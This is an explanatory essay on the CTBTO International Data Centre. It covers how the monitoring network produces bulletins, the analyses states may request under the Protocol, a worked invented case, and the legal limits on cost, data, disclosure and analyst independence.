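# The right of states to request expert technical analysis from the CTBTO International Data Centre

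## What is the International Data Centre, and what does it send to states without being asked?

The International Data Centre (IDC) is a technical office in Vienna that collects and analyses measurements from a worldwide network of stations for detecting nuclear explosions. It is part of the secretariat of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996. The centre's staff routinely send states lists and bulletins of the events the stations detect, including earthquakes, mine blasts and volcanic eruptions. Under the treaty, a state may also ask the analysts to examine a single event more closely.

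A small tremor on 16 August 1997 shows why a state might want one. It had a magnitude of about 3.5 and occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons underground until 1990. A prototype of the data centre was then running in Arlington, Virginia. According to Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, the prototype's software located the event about an hour after it happened. Experts there studied it a few days later and published a location under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site, where the water is about 400 metres deep. Richards and Kim did not think a nuclear test there was credible and concluded that the event was an earthquake.

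Governments took longer to decide what the event was. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), a report from Norway's seismological monitoring institute, NORSAR, says that the prototype centre's first analysis had allowed for a source on land and for signals like those of an explosion, which worried the United States and several other countries. Richards and Kim, however, write that the automatic and reviewed locations were close together and that all the margins of error lay at sea. At the end of August US spokesmen were talking of "explosive characteristics", and in late September officials still called the event unresolved. Russia denied any test. The United States needed more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), and even then the CIA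 had not decided whether the event was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion.

Part of the trouble was that the nearest station of the treaty network, in northern Norway, was out of service that day. Seismologists looked outside the network and found a station in northern Finland that had recorded both the 1997 event and a Soviet nuclear explosion in 1990. The 1997 event had produced weaker compressional waves, relative to its shear waves, than the explosion had, which is typical of an earthquake. "Beyond routine" here means roughly this kind of work, in which someone has to pick out one event, find outside data and choose the right explosion to compare it with.

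Such puzzles recur. Less than a month later, a magnitude 4 earthquake struck directly under the US test site in Nevada. More recently, *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026) reported that North Korea's tests had triggered nearly 1,400 earthquakes since the last test.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

Under Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022 edition, published by the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO), a state that joins agrees not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for another purpose. It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's.

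The treaty will enter into force 180 days after ratification by all 44 states in its Annex 2, which took part in the last stage of the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Each of them therefore has something close to a veto. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified by the end of 2025, including 35 of the 44. Tonga, which is not an Annex 2 state, ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the IPU, the international organisation of parliaments. This brought the CTBTO's count to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but nine Annex 2 states still have to ratify. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed (CTBTO, 2025). The moment is also unpromising, because the United States and Russia both threatened in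 late 2025 to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

In the meantime, all the signatories belong to a Preparatory Commission, which they set up in November 1996. Its job is to have the verification system ready when the treaty takes effect and to secure the remaining signatures and ratifications. A Provisional Technical Secretariat does the daily work. It opened in Vienna in March 1997 and had 325 fixed-term staff at the end of 2025, 103 of them in the IDC's division. "CTBTO" usually means this Commission and its secretariat, although strictly speaking the organisation of that name will not exist until the treaty takes effect.

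The Protocol, the part of the treaty that sets out the monitoring system, gives rights to States Parties, meaning states that the treaty binds once it is in force. The states that receive data today are States Signatories, which have signed the treaty and take part in the preparatory phase. They already get the measurements and bulletins, but they cannot yet get an on-site inspection, which is a search of a limited area for evidence of a nuclear explosion.

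### The monitoring network

The data come from the International Monitoring System (IMS), which uses four technologies and will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete.

Seismic stations measure ground movement. They matter most for detecting a secret test. *CTBTO*, a manual chapter mostly by IDC scientists (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), explains that a state would most likely conduct such a test underground, where every nuclear explosion since 1980 has taken place. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound that travels long distances through the ocean, using underwater microphones or seismometers on steep-sided islands. Infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, of the kind that an explosion in the atmosphere produces.

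Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also sample it for radioactive gases. These samples can show whether an explosion was nuclear, since many of the substances the stations detect come only from nuclear fission. The results are sometimes hard to interpret because the atmosphere contains a highly variable background of radioactive xenon, which the CTBTO has been running a project to understand since 2008.

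The secretariat certifies a station once it meets the technical specifications. The network is fairly near completion:

| Network | Planned | Certified at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | 14 |

### From a tremor to a bulletin

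Primary seismic stations transmit data continuously, and the specifications require the data to reach Vienna in less than five minutes. Software there compares the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a set threshold.

A single detection is weak evidence of an event, since a passing disturbance at one site can cause it. The software therefore looks for a single source, with one place and one time, that would explain the arrivals at several stations. It does this in three passes, the third of which produces an automatic event list called SEL3. Auxiliary stations, which supply data when the IDC requests it, help to determine each event's location, depth and magnitude.

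Human analysts then review the automatic list to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin. According to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, about 60 per cent of the bulletin's events grew out of the automatic list. The rest come from other procedures, including searches from scratch. The starting point for the analysts' review is due to change, because in 2025 the signatories' technical working group approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that combines prior expectations with the recorded signals, as the new basis.

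The last routine step is event screening, in which the IDC applies agreed numerical criteria to mark events that look natural, or man-made but non-nuclear. The most effective criterion, according to Coyne and colleagues, compares two magnitudes of the same event, one from waves that travel through the Earth's interior and one from waves that travel along its surface. An explosion has a smaller surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same interior-wave magnitude. Other criteria use the event's depth or its position offshore. The screened bulletin includes a score for how far each event meets the criteria. Failing to meet them does not make an event a suspected test, because it may have been too small for the necessary measurements.

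These lists and bulletins, together with executive summaries of the data and of the network's performance, are the core of what the Protocol calls standard products. States can receive them automatically and free of charge, along with the underlying measurements. The states themselves are responsible for judging what any event was.

A current dispute shows the limits of this routine work. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, China's test site. A US official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, replied in a first CTBTO statement (2026) that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test then, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. Eleven days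 afterwards, a second CTBTO statement (2026) added that the stations had registered two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear test, equivalent to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, and Floyd said the cause could not be assessed with confidence from these data alone.

Neither event is in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Kitov found only one entry for the area that day, a much stronger event 80 minutes later. He estimates that for this part of Asia the bulletin is complete only down to about magnitude 4, so it omits many smaller events. A government that wanted to know about the signals of 22 June 2020 would have learned nothing from the bulletin and would have needed the recordings. The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of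 "decoupled" tests, the muffled kind it says China carried out. China has called the allegation "entirely unfounded", as Singh (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

### National data centres

Re-examining the recordings takes expertise. A state's own experts usually work at its national data centre, which receives IMS data and IDC products and analyses them for the government. The Protocol commits the IDC to helping states develop this expertise, which suggests that the negotiators did not expect every state to have it.

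Thirty years on, the differences between states are still very large. Norway's national data centre, NORSAR, has given the IDC software for tracking how small an event the network can detect, plus an archive of 20 years of historical data. The US centre has supplied a program for interactive analysis, which 25 other national centres have helped test. But some signatories have had no centre. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to change this, National Data Centres for All. The CTBTO reports that 17 states have since set up or revived a centre, 13 have opened or reactivated the secure accounts that signatories use, and 19 have received equipment. The newest centres, from 2025, are in Somalia and Latvia, so poverty cannot be the only reason that states have lacked one.

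The secretariat also provides free analysis software called "NDC in a box", and in 2025 it trained around 560 technicians, station operators and experts. It is unclear how much analytical skill this has produced, because the figures cover accounts, machines and course places. A state can have all of these without employing anyone who can tell a small explosion from a small earthquake. The CTBTO is still assessing the effect by tracking how much the new centres use the data and by interviewing their staff.

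One reason for the gap is money. The treaty requires the host country to pay the running costs of an auxiliary seismic station, and the CTBTO acknowledges that developing countries find this hard when the station is not part of a larger network with its own maintenance programme. A state that struggles to maintain a station is unlikely to employ specialists in small explosions. The expertise is also narrow. In 1997, analysts needed old recordings of a nuclear test and a good knowledge of which stations outside the network might have recorded the new event.

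Having experts in the country also does not guarantee that ministers hear from them. Writing about the Novaya Zemlya case, the Federation of American Scientists observed that many US policy makers had no way to get independent judgements on the technical data, even though no country had more seismologists working on the problem.

Every signatory can receive the same bulletins, but only some have the analysts to investigate a doubtful entry or a signal that never became an entry. When two powers disagree about such an event, a government without analysts has to wait or rely on someone else's assessment. The request service would let that government draw on the IDC's experts instead. Later sections consider whether states could hold the same kind of right over AI models, so that a state could ask for closer testing of a model that a developer has declared.

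## What may a state ask the data centre to do?

Section F of Part I of the Protocol contains most of the requests a state may make, and Article IV of the treaty contains one more. They range from a copy of a recording to help finding the cause of an event. The treaty text published by CTBTO gives all States Parties an equal right of verification "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities", so a government with no analysts may ask for as much as the United States.

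A government sends its request to the Director-General through its National Authority, the office that every State Party must designate for dealing with the organisation. The Director-General will head the secretariat once the treaty is in force. The government may write in any of the treaty's official languages, and the Director-General must reply in the same one.

| Request | Who may ask | Data used | Question | Result |
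|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected data and products (paragraphs 20(a) and 20(b)) | A state | Anything in the archives of the IDC or the stations | What did the network record? | Recordings, bulletins or extracts |
| Special study (paragraph 19) | A state or the organisation | IMS data | Can the published numbers be more accurate? | Updated Event Bulletin or Updated Radionuclide Report |
| Expert technical analysis (paragraph 20(c)) | A state | IMS data and relevant data from that state | What was the source of this event? | State Requested Methods Report |
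| National event screening (paragraph 21) | A state | The IDC's standard products | Which events meet this state's own criteria? | A regular screened bulletin for that state |
| Help with requirements (paragraph 22(a)) | A state | None in particular | What should the state ask for? | Advice |
| Installing a state's software (paragraph 22(b)) | A state | Data at the IDC | What does the state's own method give? | Values that the IDC does not normally calculate |
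| Sharing techniques (Article IV, paragraph 14(k)) | A state | None | How does the secretariat get its results? | Methods that the state can use itself |

### An invented event

Suppose that at 03:14 on 2 March the network detects a magnitude 3.6 tremor in the hills of a country that is on bad terms with a smaller neighbour. The Reviewed Event Bulletin places the tremor about 120 kilometres from the border, somewhere within an area of 1,600 square kilometres, at a depth between 0 and 20 kilometres. The surface waves are too weak to measure, so the IDC cannot apply its most effective screening criterion.

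Six days later, a radionuclide station 600 kilometres away collects an air sample containing 2.4 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre. The station's highest reading in the previous year was 1.0. The smaller country's government, which employs one seismologist, wants to know whether its neighbour has tested a nuclear weapon.

In *Technical Analysis (ETA) and Special Studies*, CTBTO staff members Tipka and Prior (2025) give much the same examples of what might prompt a request: elevated radionuclide levels, or seismic activity that suggests a nuclear test.

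### Data, screening rules and software

The simplest request a state can make is for data. Under paragraph 20(a), it can place a standing order, such as one for every bulletin entry within 500 kilometres of its borders plus the continuous recordings of the five nearest stations. Paragraph 20(b) covers one-off requests for older material and includes interactive access to the IDC's database. A state can also get data through the IDC that only the stations have kept.

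In the invented case, the government could get the recordings of 2 March, several years of xenon measurements from the same station, and the bulletin entries for all earlier events in those hills. The bulletin entries may be the most useful of these for a country with one seismologist. If they list 40 earthquakes there since 2000, another would not be very surprising. But the data come without an interpretation, and 40 past earthquakes do not show that this event was one too.

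The neighbour probably has its own seismometers outside the network and closer to the event. Under Article IV, the secretariat coordinates requests from one state to another for additional data. The government can therefore ask for the data through the secretariat, although the provision does not itself oblige the neighbour to hand it over.

National event screening works differently because it runs all the time. Under paragraph 21, a state can set its own criteria in addition to the agreed ones, and the IDC must apply the state's criteria regularly and automatically to whichever standard products the state chooses. According to *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, an article-by-article US commentary that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, this is meant to give states information in the form and volume they want for their national judgements.

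The small country might ask the IDC to mark every event of magnitude 3 or more within 300 kilometres of its borders that could be shallower than 10 kilometres. The tremor of 2 March meets all the conditions, but so might 25 other events in the same year. The government would learn which events deserve attention, but not what caused them. The rule would also be more useful for the next event than for the March tremor, which the government already knows about.

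IDC staff also help states work out which data they need and how to screen them, under paragraph 22(a). For example, they might advise the small country not to lower its threshold from magnitude 3 to magnitude 2, since the bulletin omits many events that small. Under paragraph 22(c), they also help states build up a national data centre.

Paragraph 22(b) is useful mainly to states that already have expert analysts, because the state has to supply its own software. The IDC installs the software in Vienna and uses it to calculate values that are not in the IDC's operational manual. Suppose the government had a program that scored each new signal for its resemblance to past blasts at a certain copper mine. A high score for the tremor of 2 March would be a useful clue, but it would be only as reliable as the program, which someone in the country would have to write first.

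Finally, Article IV, paragraph 14(k) entitles a state to the techniques that the secretariat uses to compile, store, process, analyse and report on data. The seismologist could use them to repeat the IDC's depth calculation and see why its margin of error is so wide, but they would provide no new information about the event. This right matters most to a government that wants to check a result it distrusts.

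### Special studies

A state can have the IDC's experts take a fresh look at the evidence by requesting either a special study or expert technical analysis. The two are easy to confuse, but the drafters listed special studies among the "standard products" and expert technical analysis among the "services to States Parties".

In a special study, experts review IMS data in depth "to improve the estimated values for the standard signal and event parameters". For a tremor, these parameters include the time, location, depth and magnitude, each with a margin of error. For an air sample, they include the amounts of certain radioactive substances. These are 84 fission and activation products in particles and four forms of xenon, according to *RN analysis in 25 years CTBT* (2021), a poster on the IDC's radionuclide work.

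The same poster suggests why such values might need a second look. Most samples are close to the background level, and a signal may consist of only a few counts in the detector. The routine estimate also assumes that the concentration in the air stayed constant while the station was sampling. If a plume passed over in a few hours, that assumption is wrong, and an expert may notice the error.

A special study is the only request in the table that the organisation itself can also make. The Protocol does not specify which of the organisation's bodies would decide to request one. The wider right makes sense because everyone uses the bulletin, so a wrong depth in it affects all the states that rely on it.

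CTBTO's *Expert Meetings on Special Studies (SPS) and Expert Technical Analysis (ETA)*, the announcement of a meeting in Vienna in October 2025, lists two possible outputs of a special study. An Updated Event Bulletin gives revised values for an event that the seismic, hydroacoustic or infrasound stations detected, and an Updated Radionuclide Report does the same for radionuclide measurements.

For the tremor of 2 March, analysts might re-read the arrival times and add signals from two auxiliary stations. Suppose the Updated Event Bulletin then gives an area of 600 square kilometres instead of 1,600, a depth of 0 to 6 kilometres and a magnitude of 3.5. Suppose also that the Updated Radionuclide Report gives a xenon-133 concentration of 2.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre, plus or minus 0.3. The bulletin would not mention the copper mine or an army range that had worried ministers, but the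 government could draw the new area on a map and find that it includes the mine and no longer includes the range.

Once the treaty is in force, an on-site inspection may not cover more than 1,000 square kilometres, so inspectors could search all of the smaller, revised area but not all of the original one.

Better estimates sometimes come close to settling what the event was. If the special study had found a depth of 15 kilometres, give or take 3, the government could have stopped investigating, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep. A depth of 0 to 6 kilometres leaves an earthquake, a mine blast and a nuclear test all possible. The xenon level would still be unusually high and its source unexplained.

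A special study is limited to IMS data, so it could not have used the Finnish recordings that helped to explain the Novaya Zemlya event of 1997. A state would have had to submit those recordings to the data centre with a request for expert technical analysis.

### Expert technical analysis

Under paragraph 20(c), the IDC helps "individual States Parties", at their request, to identify the source of specific events. Its experts may analyse IMS data and "other relevant data provided by the requesting State Party". The organisation itself cannot request this help. The result counts as the requesting state's product, but all other States Parties may have it.

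The Protocol does not list the kinds of data that count as relevant. It also does not require the state to have collected the data itself, so a government could presumably pass on recordings from a university or a friendly country. This would help small states, which may have few instruments of their own near an event.

The IDC presents its analysis in a State Requested Methods Report. The secretariat has used this name since at least 2020, when it appeared in a CTBTO listing for a meeting in Daejeon, South Korea. For radionuclides, according to Liu's 2023 poster, the report builds on routine results such as the IDC's reviewed report on a sample and the laboratory's report. Analysts then use the ratios between different forms of xenon to work out which samples belong to the same event.

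A CTBTO listing for an October 2022 meeting links the Updated Radionuclide Report and the State Requested Methods Report to another product, the Standard Screened Radionuclide Event Bulletin. A fuller version of that bulletin might combine results from several samples to narrow down the region the radioactive material could have come from. Participants were also to explore which data from outside the IMS might be useful in a State Requested Methods Report. The exact contents of the reports were still a subject for discussion at the October 2025 meeting.

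CTBTO's *Webinar for Expert Meetings on Special Studies and Expert Technical Analysis (ETA)*, from February 2025, calls special studies and expert technical analysis "Special Analysis", which is part of a wider group of "Requested Services". It also mentions national screened bulletins as a possible requested service that still needed refining. CTBTO's *Webinar for Expert Meetings on Special Studies (SPS) and Expert Technical Analysis*, which announces an online session on 20 October 2026, defines the two main services in almost the same words.

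The Protocol provides for requests from States Parties, but the secretariat says the IDC must also respond to requests from States Signatories. The secretariat is evidently preparing the service for today's members, although their legal claim to it is weaker than its announcements suggest.

### How far apart are the two services?

Formally, a special study improves numbers and an expert technical analysis looks for a cause, but some work could fall under either. An example is moment-tensor analysis, which was a topic for the October 2025 meeting. It uses seismic waves to estimate how the rock moved at the source. An earthquake on a fault and an explosion move rock in different ways, so the resulting numbers also give a strong hint about the cause. The secretariat's draft plan for the meeting still included "clear definitions and distinctions" between the two services.

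The distinction matters more for events that are missing from the bulletin. A special study is supposed to improve estimated values, and an event without an entry has no published location or depth to improve. The IDC may have values for the individual signals, so a special study might still be possible, but it is not well suited to such events. This problem does not arise with expert technical analysis, because paragraph 20(c) refers only to "specific events".

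Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw presented a US analysis of the signals of 22 June 2020 near Lop Nor to support the accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a commentary from a Japanese foreign-policy institute. A state that had no analysts and wanted a second opinion on these signals, for example, would do better to request expert technical analysis than a special study.

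The Reviewed Event Bulletin also omits events fairly often. Kitov describes experiments in which software searched IMS data for signals resembling those of earlier events, and experienced IDC analysts reviewed the results. They ended up with 50 to 70 per cent more events than the bulletin contained. These experiments covered selected days and areas, so the figure may not hold for the whole world.

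### What the small country would learn

In the invented case, the government now asks for expert technical analysis. It supplies recordings from two national seismometers, 140 and 190 kilometres from the tremor, which had also picked up 12 known blasts at the copper mine. It also provides daily release figures from a plant on its territory that makes radioactive isotopes for hospitals.

The plant may well be the source of the xenon. *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon* explains that producers typically irradiate their nuclear targets for only a few days and then dissolve them. If the gas escapes promptly, its mixture of xenon isotopes resembles that from a nuclear explosion. Distinguishing the two requires knowing when the plant released gas and how much, which the IMS stations do not measure.

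Suppose the analysts find that the tremor's signals look more like those from the 12 mine blasts than those from the region's earthquakes. They also calculate that a release from the plant on 5 March would have produced between 1.5 and 2.5 millibecquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre at the station, a range that includes the measured 2.2. The State Requested Methods Report would then give the government a likely source for the tremor and a different likely source for the gas, far more than it could have learned from any of the other requests.

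The analysts could also explain to a minister why the absence of xenon-135 from the sample is little evidence against a nuclear explosion. Xenon-135 has a half-life of 9.1 hours, so it would have halved almost 16 times in the six days between the tremor and the sample. Less than one part in 50,000 would have been left, so the station would probably have found none even if there had been a nuclear explosion.

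The report still could not prove that the blast was non-nuclear. Seismic and other waveform data cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, according to CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis*. A well-contained underground test may also release very little radioactive material. The plant would explain the xenon in this sample, but a small nuclear test near the mine could have leaked too little gas for the station to detect.

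## What limits are placed on the service?

The small country in the hypothetical case now has separate likely sources for the tremor and the xenon. Its neighbour can read the same report. The small country's government might have had to pay for part of the work, and it could not have forced the neighbour to hand over recordings. These limits depend on a few short phrases in the treaty and its Protocol, and the signatories have not yet agreed on what some of those phrases mean.

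### Who pays

CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) makes expert technical analysis free only "for reasonable efforts". The same condition applies when the IDC installs a state's own software. The IDC carries out special studies "at no cost to States Parties", without any condition.

Under the more general rule in Article IV, paragraph 21, the organisation pays for whatever a state selects from the "standard range" of products and services, while the state pays for the "preparation and transmission of any additional data or products". The two rules are easiest to reconcile if a reasonable effort belongs to the standard range and any further work is additional. But a government could object that paragraph 21 allows charges only for data and products, and that an analyst's extra hours are neither.

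Suppose the analysts spent 12 working days on the tremor and the xenon, and the government then asked them to simulate releases from 40 other plants, which would take another 60 days. Twelve days sounds reasonable and 72 perhaps does not, but there appears to be no public definition of "reasonable". The treaty and Protocol do not define it, and the US commentary that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts online repeats the phrase without explaining it.

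The signatories knew in 1996 that they had left this question open. The resolution that set up the Preparatory Commission came with a list of likely tasks, including agreeing "formats and procedures" for expert technical analysis and working out how to recover costs from states that exceed the free allowance of data services. The procedures are still changing, and the agenda that CTBTO published for its October 2026 webinar began with the latest versions.

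A definition of "reasonable" would most naturally go into the IDC's operational manual. The Commission drafts the manual, and the first conference of States Parties has to adopt it. Later changes need the approval of the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states that will supervise the secretariat. The states will therefore decide on the definition together, although an official in Vienna will presumably have to apply it to each request.

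A strict definition of "reasonable" would most affect the governments that need the most help. A country with one seismologist can do little of the preparatory work itself, so its requests will probably take longer than those of a country with a large data centre. But all members share the cost of free work. In late 2025 the signatories adopted a zero nominal growth budget for 2026 and 2027, according to CTBTO, so funding will not rise with prices. If the service were unlimited, one persistent government could take up much of the experts' time. An allowance in working days per event would be easier to apply than the word "reasonable" and would treat rich and poor states alike.

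### Data that the analysts cannot demand

Besides IMS data, the analysts have only what the requesting state supplies. That state can ask its neighbour for more data through the secretariat under Article IV, paragraph 14(i), but the neighbour can refuse. Each state has a general duty to cooperate in verification, but the specific duty to provide data covers only "national stations that are part of the International Monitoring System". A neighbour with 30 seismometers outside the IMS could withhold all their recordings and would have a fairly good legal case for doing so.

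The missing data could be valuable. Coxhead and Jepsen, who both worked on test-ban monitoring for the Australian government, note in *Putting the CTBT into practice* (2009) that governments and institutions have built extensive seismic networks outside the IMS, and that satellite images, including publicly available ones, may help locate or explain an event. The small country could buy and submit satellite images of the copper mine, but it could not buy the neighbour's seismic recordings.

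The treaty does offer a way to bring in national stations before a dispute arises. Under Article IV, paragraphs 27 and 28, a state may volunteer a station as a "cooperating national facility". The steps are as follows:

1. The state asks the secretariat to certify the station, and pays for the work.
2. The secretariat checks that the station meets IMS standards and arranges for the authentication of its data, so that others can tell whether anyone has altered them.
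3. If the Executive Council agrees, the secretariat designates the station and adds it to a list that goes to all States Parties.
4. When a State Party asks for the station's data for one of the permitted purposes, the IDC must call for them. The state that asked pays for the transmission.

The permitted purposes are "facilitating consultation and clarification" between states and considering requests for on-site inspections. They do not include expert technical analysis. If the neighbour had volunteered a station 60 kilometres from the tremor, the small country could perhaps obtain the recordings through a clarification request and then submit them for analysis. The treaty does not seem to forbid this indirect route.

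It is also unavailable for now, because the Executive Council that would approve a station won't exist until the treaty is in force. The rules for clarification requests are unfinished too. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) report in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the signatories' working group began drafting guidelines in 2002 and shelved them indefinitely a year later. A government planning a secret test would also be unlikely to volunteer a station next to the site.

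IMS stations add authentication signatures to their data at the source, but the requesting state's own recordings may have no such protection. The Protocol also does not require the state to submit everything it has. The small country sent recordings of 12 mine blasts; if it had left out a thirteenth that looked more like an earthquake, the analysts might never have known. Analysts can check some of the material against IMS data, but for a small event the state's own recordings may be the best available. A careful report would list what the state supplied.

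### Who owns the result and who can read it

Under paragraph 20(c), the output of an expert technical analysis counts as "a product of the requesting State Party, but shall be available" to every other State Party. It therefore does not count as the organisation's own view of the event, and the requesting state cannot keep it private.

The output also counts as the state's product when the IDC applies a state's own screening criteria (paragraph 21) or runs the state's software (paragraph 22(b)). For these two services, however, the Protocol has no clause about making the output available to others, so it is unclear whether the state may keep it to itself.

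Article IV, paragraph 14(e) may prevent a state from keeping its screening results private. It requires the secretariat to give every State Party "all data, both raw and processed, and any reporting products", and a bulletin that the IDC has sorted by a state's criteria looks like processed data. But if paragraph 14(e) already covered everything the IDC calculates, the drafters would not have needed the last clause of paragraph 20(c), which makes the results of expert technical analysis available to all States Parties. The "but" in that clause also implies that a state's product would otherwise be private. Paragraph 21 also mentions providing the screening results only "to that State Party".

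The case for keeping a state's screened bulletin private is somewhat stronger than the case for sharing it, though both are reasonable. The choice matters little, because every state already has the bulletins from which the IDC makes the screened version. Other states would miss only the screening criteria, from which they might guess what the requesting state is worried about. Withholding an expert analysis would matter more, because it contains specialists' judgements, which other governments could not reproduce by filtering the bulletins.

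The service is available to all States Parties but not to the public. At present, states get IMS data and IDC products through a website for authorised users, whom each signatory nominates through official channels, according to CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal*. An older CTBTO page limits each state to 28 users. If that limit still holds, the 187 states that had signed by the end of 2025 could have more than 5,000 users between them. The treaty requires states to protect information they receive in confidence and to use it only in connection with their treaty rights and obligations. Even so, a government that asked whether its neighbour had tested a nuclear weapon would be wise to assume that the answer might leak.

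### Should other states see the analysis?

The main argument for disclosure is that it discourages governments from using the secretariat's expertise selectively. Suppose the small country had asked about three tremors, and the analysts had attributed two to mine blasts and reached no conclusion on the third. If the reports were private, the government could publish only the third and say that experts in Vienna had been unable to rule out a test. If they were disclosed, the neighbour could respond by citing the two reports that found mine blasts.

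Other states' experts can also check the work, and governments without experts can read an analysis they helped to pay for. Coxhead and Jepsen argue similarly for cooperation between national data centres. If the centres regularly examined ambiguous events together, they say, clarifying such events would become normal, and a later request for an inspection would rest on widely accepted technical evidence. Otherwise a government's concern might seem to come "out of the blue". An IDC report that everyone can read would help in a similar way.

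The argument against disclosure is that governments often prefer to ask awkward questions in private. Chalmers and Wingo describe how this has worked under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2003 the United Kingdom told the other members that it had always tried to raise its concerns informally, bilaterally and confidentially. Some of the states it approached invited British officials to visit a facility, and some corrected their declarations under the convention.

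A more formal approach went badly. After the poisoning of Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 states used the Chemical Weapons Convention's clarification procedure to question Russia. Russia called their suspicions "far-fetched" and used its reply to circulate previously confidential correspondence involving Germany, France, Sweden and the convention's secretariat.

The comparison is imperfect because those 45 states questioned Russia directly, whereas a state asking for technical analysis sends its request to the IDC and need not accuse anyone. But the coordinates of the event would usually show which country was under suspicion. The request would also make it clear to everyone that the government could not answer the question itself, which some ministers would find embarrassing.

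Disclosure may also make a state reluctant to supply sensitive data. In the invented case, the government provided daily release figures from its isotope plant, which might interest the plant's competitors. Paragraph 20(c) makes "the output" available but has no rule about the data used to produce it. Article IV, paragraph 8 requires the organisation to protect confidential information about "civil and military activities and facilities" that it obtains during verification, and the general duty to share information with all states is subject to that paragraph. The IDC could therefore probably publish its estimate of the xenon that would have reached the station and withhold the daily figures.

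The neighbour might then ask why it should trust an estimate it cannot check, and could cite the reference to "raw" data in paragraph 14(e). The same issue would arise if the state had supplied intelligence. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a government may be unable to share such evidence without revealing its collection methods, and that other governments may not believe the evidence anyway. The 1996 list of tasks included confidentiality procedures, which would need to specify which inputs other states may see.

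On balance, disclosure still seems the better rule, because without it an international body's staff would become private consultants whose clients could quote them as they pleased. But the rule burdens some states more than others. The United States can study a suspicious tremor at its own data centre without telling anyone, while a country without analysts can get comparable help from the IDC only if every other State Party may see the result.

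### Equality and abuse

The "equal right of verification" in Article IV, paragraph 4 presumably prevents the secretariat from putting a government's request first because that government pays more of the budget. It does not guarantee every request the same amount of work or an equally quick answer, and the secretariat has drafted criteria for ranking requests. A state that falls two full years behind with its contributions normally loses its vote in the organisation, but the treaty does not take away its access to data or analysis. If a state fails to correct a compliance problem by the deadline it was given, the conference of States Parties may suspend its "rights and privileges" under the treaty, which would presumably include the right to request an analysis.

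States must also refrain from "any abuse of the right of verification". The Executive Council can consider complaints of abuse, ask the state concerned to correct the situation within a set time, and take the matter to the conference. If a state's request for an on-site inspection is frivolous or abusive, the Council may also charge the state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the Council. The treaty lists no such penalties for requests for analysis.

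Abuse would also be hard to define. If a government sent 200 requests a year about its neighbour's quarry blasts, the neighbour would call this harassment, but the government could reply that it has no analysts and that the service exists for this purpose. The limit on free work might restrain such requests more effectively than the ban on abuse. Requests outside the treaty's subject are easier to reject. For example, a government could not have the IDC assess the earthquake risk at the site of a planned dam.

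### Independence of the analysts

The secretariat's staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any Government", and governments must not try to influence them. The requesting state chooses the event and supplies extra data, but it has no say in what the analysts conclude. The report still counts as that state's product, even if the findings embarrass it. If the analysts had found that the xenon came from the country's own plant and that the tremor was an ordinary earthquake, its neighbour could have read that result.

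The treaty and Protocol contain safeguards for on-site inspections that do not apply to an analysis in Vienna. No citizen of the requesting or the inspected state may serve on the inspection team, and the inspected state may comment on the draft report. A seismologist from the neighbouring country could therefore work on the small country's request for analysis, and the neighbour has no right to comment before other states see the result.

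The first gap may be tolerable, since the IDC's division has only about a hundred fixed-term staff and a ban could exclude the one person who knows the region's geology. The second is harder to defend, because the neighbour may know that a mine fired a large blast at 03:14 that morning, and letting it tell the analysts could prevent a mistake.

### No deadline

Special studies and expert technical analyses have no deadlines. Paragraph 20 of the Protocol provides for "timely" access to data and products and lists expert technical analysis among the ways of supporting that access. A government that had waited a year could therefore complain that the IDC was slow, but not that it had missed a deadline.

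Other parts of the treaty are much stricter. A state has 48 hours to answer a clarification request, and the Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request for an on-site inspection. Approval requires at least 30 of the Council's 51 votes. Some of the evidence inspectors look for fades quickly. Coxhead and Jepsen, for example, recommend setting up seismometers early in an inspection to detect the short-lived aftershocks of an underground explosion.

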